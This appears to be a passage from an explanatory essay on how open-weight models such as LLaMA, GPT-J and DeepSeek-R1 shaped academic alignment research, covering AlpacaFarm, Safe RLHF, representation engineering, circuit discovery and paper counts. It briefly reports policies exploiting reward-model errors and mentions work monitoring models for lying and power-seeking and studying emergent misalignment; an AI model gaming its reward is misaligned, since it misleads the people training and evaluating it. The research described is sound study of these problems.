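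The random reversals helped the simulator reproduce a problem seen with human feedback. If a policy trains for too long against a reward model, it begins to exploit the reward model's errors, and people like its answers less. Dubois and colleagues saw this decline with human feedback and with their noisy simulated raters, but not with a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt, which would have misled researchers into training for too long. But the noise made the simulator a poor way to train a finished model. People preferred the model to text-davinci-003 44% of the time before PPO training and 43% after PPO training on noisy simulated feedback. The figure was 50% after training on the consistent GPT-4 prompt and 55% after training on human feedback.

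The comparison also tested methods that had previously worked only on simpler tasks. Quark had removed most of GPT-2's toxic output in 2022. On open-ended instructions, it scored 35.6% in simulation, slightly below the 36.7% of the model it started from, while PPO and DPO both reached 46.8%. A method that lowers a classifier's toxicity scores may therefore do little to improve an assistant. This is a good argument that the earlier experiments on GPT-2 were too narrow, but the weakness lies at least partly in the tasks, since researchers could have given GPT-J harder ones.

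For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned all their models from LLaMA-7B. GPT-J would have been a weaker but usable starting point. On the same 805 evaluation instructions, Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred a tuned OPT-6.7B to text-davinci-003 about a quarter of the time. The margin of error in AlpacaFarm was under two percentage points, so researchers starting from a model at that level could still tell whether a training method helped.

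The simulated raters would have been harder to replace. Dubois and colleagues state that their approach assumes access to a model much more powerful than the ones under study. They used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and other OpenAI models. The study's timing therefore probably depended as much on OpenAI's API as on Meta's weights.

The most flattering result, in which a 7-billion-parameter model seems to beat ChatGPT, also calls for caution. People preferred the best PPO model to text-davinci-003 55% of the time, and preferred ChatGPT to text-davinci-003 53% of the time. But Dubois and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and both the people and the simulated raters liked longer answers. In a related evaluation without this limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

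### Separate scores for help and harm

A Peking University group separated judgments of helpfulness from judgments of harm, first in a dataset and then in a training method. A detailed answer to a question about committing a crime may be very helpful to the person asking and harmful to others, so a rater who has to pick the better of two such answers mixes both considerations in one choice.

Ji, Liu and colleagues released the *BeaverTails* dataset in July 2023. They took prompts that Anthropic and others had published to draw out harmful answers, and had Alpaca-7B answer each one several times. More than 70 crowdworkers checked the answers against 14 categories of harm, including privacy violations, self-harm and terrorism, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

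The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs, with several people judging each pair. It also has 361,903 pairs of answers compared for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed on whether an answer was safe about 82% of the time, but on which of two answers was more helpful or more harmless only 61% to 62% of the time.

In October, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, described the training method in full. They trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness data. The cost model gives each answer a number C(y), which should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. If y_w is the more harmful of two answers and y_l the less harmful, the loss is

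L = −log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

Here s is +1 if crowdworkers labelled the answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The first term is the usual pairwise loss, which only puts the answers in order. The other two terms set zero as the boundary between harmful and harmless answers. If a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a harmless one has a cost of −1, the loss is 0.49. If the harmless answer's cost is 1 instead, the order is still right, but that answer is on the wrong side of zero and the loss rises to 1.75.

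Dai and colleagues then trained the language model to earn as high an average reward as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit. They did this by maximising the reward minus λ times the cost, and adjusting λ during training. An invented example shows how it works:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but harmful | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
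| Refusal with an explanation | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and refusals like this one score better. When the model is safe enough, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights. Extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and moderate ones did not perform as well as the adjustable λ.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's after three rounds of training. People also rated the final model more helpful than Alpaca, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. However, the group built the test set itself, partly from prompts it had gathered during training. The limit also applies to the average cost, so some harmful answers can get through.

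Crowdworkers agreed with each other somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. *BeaverTails* reports a larger effect on the trained models. GPT-4 preferred the Safe RLHF model to Alpaca about 86% of the time for helpfulness and 83% for harmlessness, compared with 65% and 69% for a model trained on combined preferences.

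*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes the Safe RLHF cost model because its pairwise term has to give one of two answers a higher cost even when both are harmless. The paper gives examples of safe answers that the model classified as unsafe, and proposes a differently trained cost model based on Llama 2.

Dai and colleagues said they started with Alpaca-7B because it could hold a basic conversation and was small enough for the whole procedure, and because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. The mix of answers matters because a model learns little from comparisons between equally bad answers. GPT-J as released would have been a poor choice, since it often continued a request instead of answering it.

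A tuned GPT-J or OPT might have worked quite well, because the starting model did not need to be safe. The tuned OPT-6.7B gave toxic replies to about half of Wang, Ivison and colleagues' hateful prompts, which suggests the same kind of mixed behaviour, though on a different test. Good instruction data and funding would still have been hard to get before 2023. Dai and colleagues list the high cost of RLHF among their limitations; they had free model weights but still had to pay 70 crowdworkers.

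Other researchers reused the Peking group's materials. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used 10,000 BeaverTails examples and the accompanying reward and cost models to test a multi-objective version of DPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) used the Alpaca instructions and the Peking group's preference data to train its own models. Once a few groups had built on Alpaca, newcomers had a practical reason to use it too, which had little to do with its quality.

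### Representation engineering and the need for chat models

The studies of GPT-2 small explained a behaviour by tracing individual attention heads, which takes a lot of manual work. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed starting with a whole concept, such as honesty, and looking for the pattern of activations that goes with it. The 21 researchers came from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, EleutherAI and seven American universities.

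"Representation Engineering" locates a concept in a model by recording the model's activations on texts that contain different amounts of that concept. A prompt might ask the model to consider the amount of happiness in a scenario, and then end with "The amount of happiness is". A linear model fitted to the activations gives a direction called a reading vector, which can be used to monitor the model or to steer it by changing its activations. The paper applies this approach to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and memorised text, among other subjects. On TruthfulQA, it reports an improvement of 18.1 percentage points over ordinary zero-shot answers, without using labels of which answers were true.

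Zou and colleagues could have searched for concepts in GPT-J, since the CCS study had already probed it for truth. But they also studied what they call functions, which are things a model does, such as lying or following an instruction. To study a function, they compared a model's activations when it carries out the function with its activations when it does not. If a base model ignores an instruction to lie, researchers can't learn anything about lying from this comparison.

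Zou and colleagues therefore used chat models for this part, and explained that instruction tuning had given models more kinds of functions to study. By October 2023 academics could download several chat models, including Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF and released in July. This work is the clearest case here of research that GPT-J and OPT could not have supported as released. Instruction-tuned models from 2022, such as Flan-T5, might have supported some of it, but their short answers would have given researchers less behaviour to compare. Academics could also use open assistant models to test how robust safety training is.

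The approach has since become its own field. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, still separates reading a model's representations from using them to control its output.

### Why some researchers stayed with GPT-2 and Pythia

Interpretability researchers had less reason to switch to LLaMA. In April 2023, two months after LLaMA's release, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated part of the work that Wang and colleagues had done by hand to find the circuit in GPT-2 small (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*). Three of the five researchers on the Conmy paper were at University College London or Cambridge, so this was academic research by the usual test.

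The ACDC algorithm treats a model as a graph in which each edge carries information from one component to another. It uses activation patching to look for the edges that a behaviour depends on. Researchers tried it on a circuit in GPT-2 small that recognises when one number should be greater than another, such as when a sentence gives the first and last years of a war. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It also recovered all five types of component in the known circuit.

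LLaMA would have been a worse choice for this experiment because nobody had mapped its circuits. If ACDC had returned 68 edges in LLaMA-7B, Conmy and colleagues would have had no independent way to check whether those edges were correct. The search would also have covered about 50 times as many possible connections, because LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads compared with 144 in GPT-2 small, and the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

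Researchers still study known circuits for the same reason. *MechRL* (Khadka, May 2026), from the University of Southern Mississippi, used reinforcement learning to train a single program to find circuits for 12 behaviours of GPT-2 small. The program also recovered known circuits for behaviours that were not in its training, but it did not match a separate search for each behaviour on either efficiency or circuit size.

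In the second example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) mainly studied Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, although LLaMA-class models were easy to get by then. The researchers were affiliated with EleutherAI, the research training programme MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, so this wasn't university work. It is still good evidence that the research didn't require a LLaMA-class model.

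They wanted to deal with the fact that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It takes an activation vector x and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of M is the direction of one feature, and c gives the strength of each feature in x. With twice as many features as dimensions, one of their usual settings, the autoencoder for the smaller Pythia has 1,024 features for vectors of 512 numbers. Training minimises

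‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is small if the features add up to the original vector. The second is the sum of the strengths, so it pushes the autoencoder to represent each vector with only a few features.

One of the features they found responded almost only to apostrophes. Removing it lowered the model's prediction of "s" the most, as expected for a feature that helps complete words like "let's". In an automatic test, GPT-4 described each feature, and a language model used the description to predict where the feature would be active. By this measure, the features were easier to interpret than neurons, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one.

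Pythia suited this work because its activation vectors are short, so the autoencoders were small and took little compute to train. EleutherAI had also published its training data, the Pile, so Cunningham and colleagues could collect activations on text from the same source. They tested their features on the Mary-and-John task, which they described as simple and already studied by others, and used the ACDC algorithm to choose which features to patch. Both the task and the algorithm came from earlier work on GPT-2. Changing a few of their features altered the model's answer as much as changing a larger number of directions from a standard statistical method.

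### DeepSeek-R1 and later releases

People have since credited newer models with opening up safety research, as they did with LLaMA. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that the release of DeepSeek-R1 "enabled independent safety research of near-frontier models". The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

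They cite two examples, one from the interpretability company Goodfire and one from Zhou and colleagues. Interpretability researchers need R1's weights, just as they needed GPT-J's. Studying how a strong model represents its own extended reasoning requires R1 in particular, because Alpaca does not reason at that length.

To study emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein had to further train a related model, DeepSeek-V3.1. They needed a model of its size to test whether larger models are more susceptible, which they could not have done with LLaMA-7B or GPT-J.

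The claim about R1 is narrower than the claim that academics could not do alignment research before 2023. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. Researchers who want to study systems close to the frontier therefore have to keep moving to newer releases, and each release makes some experiments possible for the first time. EleutherAI had given similar reasons for its releases, as had Taori and colleagues for theirs.

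R1 also brought back the heavy hardware requirements that LLaMA had eased. Even at 8 bits each, its 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB, nearly twice as much as OPT-175B's at 16 bits, and holding them takes at least nine 80 GB graphics cards. A university group with one or two cards can instead run the much smaller models that DeepSeek also released, which were trained on R1's outputs.

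## Paper counts and the other causes of growth in 2023

Counts of papers, rather than individual studies, are needed to test the claim that alignment research was rare at universities before 2023. An ideal dataset would list every alignment paper with a university author, its date, the model it used and whether the work needed the model's weights. Each published count covers only part of this.

### Highly cited papers that needed weights

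In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied what researchers do with open models that they couldn't do with closed ones. All three work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They chose eight families of open models and searched for papers that named one in the title or abstract. They reviewed the most cited papers, up to 100 per family, and kept those whose authors had used the model in a way that required its weights. Prompting an open model didn't count, because an API would have been enough.

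The table shows the four largest groups of papers they kept. The third column counts all the papers they found with at least two citations.

| Family | Release | Papers found | Needed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | 1,163 | 49 of 100 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 522 | 58 of 100 |
| Mistral | October 2023 | 197 | 66 of 100 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 226 | 50 of 100 |

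Researchers who wrote about GPT-2 needed its weights almost as often as those who wrote about Llama 2. Even in random samples of this size, a gap of nine papers could easily be due to chance.

The totals in the third column are harder to compare. Miller and colleagues ran both searches in September 2024, 67 months after OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 and 14 months after Meta released Llama 2. GPT-2 therefore averaged about 17 papers a month and Llama 2 about 37. But far more people were working on language models by 2023, so Llama 2 would probably have attracted papers faster even if it had been no more useful than GPT-2.

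Across all eight families, 67% of the papers that needed weights involved fine-tuning and 27% involved examining a model's internals. Of the papers that needed weights, 87% had at least one author at an educational institution and half had at least one at a company. Miller and colleagues point out that academics are more likely than companies to publish, which probably explains much of this difference.

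The paper counts included research of every kind, from chemistry to running models on phones, so they don't show how much of it was about alignment. Two of the GPT-2 papers, for example, were influential academic work that depended on the model's weights before LLaMA existed, but neither was alignment research. One, by Stanford researchers in 2021, introduced prefix-tuning, a lightweight alternative to ordinary fine-tuning, and has more than 4,000 citations. The other, by university researchers in 2022, used GPT-2 to demonstrate a faster way of computing attention and has more than 2,000 citations.

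The study also leaves out GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT, BLOOM and the original LLaMA. Miller and colleagues chose model families partly by their downloads in 2024 and their appearances on a performance leaderboard, which works against older models. They acknowledge that these criteria also exclude models that researchers value for other reasons, such as published training data or saved checkpoints, which were among GPT-NeoX-20B's main attractions.

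The 49 GPT-2 papers also run to 2024, so some came out after LLaMA. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the top 100 probably over-represent the early years, but the published totals don't show by how much. Miller and colleagues have released their list of papers and annotations, so anyone could sort it by date and pick out the alignment studies.

### Totals by year

*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts papers about large language models at 77 leading computer science conferences. The researchers used a Llama 3.1 model to identify these papers from their titles and abstracts. The last column is calculated from the study's totals.

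| Year | Papers | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | – |
| 2020 | 1,105 | +120% |
| 2021 | 1,595 | +44% |
| 2022 | 2,027 | +27% |
| 2023 | 3,854 | +90% |
| 2024 | 7,109 | +84% |

Growth slowed every year until 2022 and then picked up sharply. If it had stayed at 27%, there would have been about 2,580 papers in 2023 and 3,270 in 2024. The actual total for 2024 was more than twice that. But these counts cover papers on language models in general, and yearly totals can't separate the effect of LLaMA from that of ChatGPT, which came out less than three months earlier.

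Xia and colleagues also ranked institutions by their number of papers. Google came first or second every year from 2019 to 2023, but by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua and Zhejiang were among the leaders. Xia and colleagues think open models probably helped, along with more collaboration with industry and a broader focus on AI at universities. They didn't test any of these explanations, and they describe the universities' rise as steady, not a jump in 2023. A ranking of individual institutions is also weak evidence about universities as a group, which could have published most of the papers even while Google was first.

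There was already plenty of research on language models before LLaMA. In *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) found 5,752 publications in a search that ended on 20 February 2023, four days before Meta's announcement. Many of these papers have nothing to do with models that generate text, because the search terms included BERT, a Google model from 2018 that researchers mostly used for tasks such as classifying text. One of the five themes they identified was critical studies, which covers bias, transparency and effects on society and is close to safety research in the broad sense.

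Counts of safety papers vary widely with the definition. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts work on safety, ethics, robustness and governance. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports ETO's finding that such papers increased from around 1,800 in 2017 to over 7,000 in 2022. This is a rise of 315%, or about 33% a year on average. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that all AI research somewhat more than doubled over the same period. Safety research was therefore growing faster than the rest of the field well before LLaMA, although it was only about 2% of the total.

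ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update with data to the end of 2023, reports "an especially big jump in 2023". The jump fits the common account that 2023 was a turning point. But ETO's definition is so broad that the jump could include many papers on ethics or regulation whose authors never ran a language model.

Growth also differed between countries. ETO's *AI safety* page shows that from 2019 to 2024 the yearly number of English-language safety papers rose by 66% in the United States and 365% in China. People in both countries could download LLaMA after the leak, so its release can't explain this difference by itself. Open weights may have mattered more in China, where OpenAI did not offer its API, but Chinese safety research could also have grown mainly because Chinese AI research grew overall. The 2019–2024 figures don't show whether China's growth accelerated after February 2023.

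A narrower count gives the best support for the claim that early safety research was rare. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. It reports that the number of safety papers at these conferences grew more than 100-fold from 2019 to 2026, which implies that there were very few in 2019. Their share of accepted papers grew more than 25-fold, and rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024. Studies begun in response to LLaMA would have appeared around then, but so would studies begun in response to ChatGPT or GPT-4.

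None of these safety totals shows which models the researchers used. Bucknall and Trager's sample does separate open models from APIs, but it contains only 66 papers and has no yearly counts.

### What researchers used after ChatGPT

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) is a much larger study that does record models, but it covers all of science. It searched the full text of 21 million papers for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to judge whether each paper used the model or only mentioned it. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

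Dunivin separates papers that used a single model family from those that used several. Single-family papers are better evidence of researchers' preferences because the researchers had to choose one family. GPT models accounted for 80.9% of these papers in 2023, falling to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Llama peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then fell to 8.6%. In papers that compared several families, Llama peaked earlier, at 58.7% in 2024, and had fallen to 41.3% by 2026. Qwen, a mostly open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 22.0% of single-family papers and 62.1% of multi-family papers.

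The 2023 figure of 80.9% doesn't quite measure the use of closed models, because Dunivin's software assigns numbered GPT releases to one GPT family and so probably counts studies of GPT-2. A separate classification marks each release as open or closed if the paper names the release. Among single-family papers with enough information about their authors, 12.8% used an open-weight family in 2023, compared with 35.8% in 2026.

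In LLaMA's first year, scientists who used only one family of language models overwhelmingly chose OpenAI's. This suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did more than LLaMA to bring language models into science as a whole. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because the sample includes medical researchers and others who had no reason to examine a model's activations. The data also start less than two months before LLaMA's release, which is too late for a before-and-after comparison.

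Dunivin argues that researchers choose a model for its capability, price and language coverage, and because of the institutions they work in, rather than because it is open. The decline of Llama and the rise of Qwen fit this argument well, although Dunivin acknowledges that the data don't show why researchers chose the models they did. If researchers chose models the same way in 2022, that helps explain why OPT and BLOOM attracted little alignment research despite being open.

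Open language models came before closed ones, though the common account also tends to reverse this order. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as having changed over the past decade from mainly scientific artefacts, such as BERT and Google's T5, into commercial products. Anyone could download BERT and T5, so researchers were used to working with open models. The paper cites surveys showing that the use of closed models in research is now common and in many cases growing. On this view, LLaMA narrowed a gap between the open models available to academics and the best closed ones, which had been wide for a few years.

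### Separating LLaMA from the other causes

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and five days later OpenAI began selling API access to the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of text-davinci-003's price. GPT-4 followed on 14 March, and on 22 March a widely reported open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems. Because these events were close together, timing alone can't separate their effects, but each should have increased a somewhat different kind of research.

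| Possible cause | Where growth should appear |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | from spring 2023, in work that needs weights, with researchers switching from GPT-J and OPT |
| ChatGPT | from December 2022, in work on older open models as well as new ones |
| GPT-4 | in studies that test it, or use it to judge answers or write training data |
| Cheaper API access | in studies that only prompt models, especially those that need many outputs |
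| New funding | a year or so after the grants, in the groups that received them |
| Public concern | in ethics and governance as well as technical work |

Conference deadlines could help separate ChatGPT's effect from LLaMA's. The ICLR 2023 deadline was in September 2022, before either release. The ICML 2023 deadline was in January 2023, between the two releases, and the NeurIPS 2023 deadline was in May, after both. If safety papers had already become more common at ICML, LLaMA couldn't be the reason. This test would probably underestimate ChatGPT's effect, since few people can complete a study in the two months between its release and the ICML deadline. According to the LessWrong post, the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, but separating the two effects would require comparing their 2023 editions.

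The effect of cheaper API access is easier to separate from LLaMA's, because APIs support a different kind of work. Miller and colleagues also reviewed highly cited papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, and all 129 that used these models prompted them. They had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model. APIs had also become less useful for research in one respect by then. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1 that lets researchers see the probability of any token they choose. Lower API prices therefore can't account for much growth in interpretability or in new training methods, except where researchers used an API to generate data or judge results.

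Funding was probably not a major cause of the papers that appeared in 2023. Money for academic alignment research was not new, since Open Philanthropy had already supported ROME and MEMIT in 2022. Two prominent new sources came too late in the year to have much effect on these papers. The US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million in grants for safe AI systems in October 2023, and OpenAI announced a $10 million fund for alignment research in December. Both could have contributed to later growth, and counting the funders named in papers' acknowledgements would show how much.

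Public concern could have affected every kind of safety research, but it isn't obvious how LLaMA could have increased the number of papers on AI regulation. If the 2023 jump in ETO's counts was as large for governance papers as for technical papers on language models, public concern or ChatGPT would explain it better than LLaMA.

The most useful comparison would be between circuit tracing, for which GPT-2 was already good enough, and studies of refusal, which needed an assistant model. Both need model weights. As an invented example, suppose circuit papers rose from 20 a year to 60 and refusal papers from 5 to 45. If refusal papers had also tripled, there would have been 15, so the other 30 might be due to better open models. But ChatGPT also made people more interested in assistants than in base models, so some of those 30 would be due to ChatGPT. According to the LessWrong post, interpretability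 is the largest area of safety research at the three conferences. This suggests that much of the field's work has been of a kind that did not have to wait for LLaMA. But the post's total covers all the years to 2026, and many of those papers may have studied newer models.

Even perfect counts couldn't fully separate the causes of growth, because some projects, such as Alpaca, needed both LLaMA's weights and OpenAI's models. A paper that used LLaMA also didn't necessarily depend on Meta's decision to release it. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi began releasing its open Falcon models in June 2023, and Mistral followed in October. Without LLaMA, some of the 2023 studies might have appeared a few months later using one of these models, unless LLaMA was part of the reason the developers released them.
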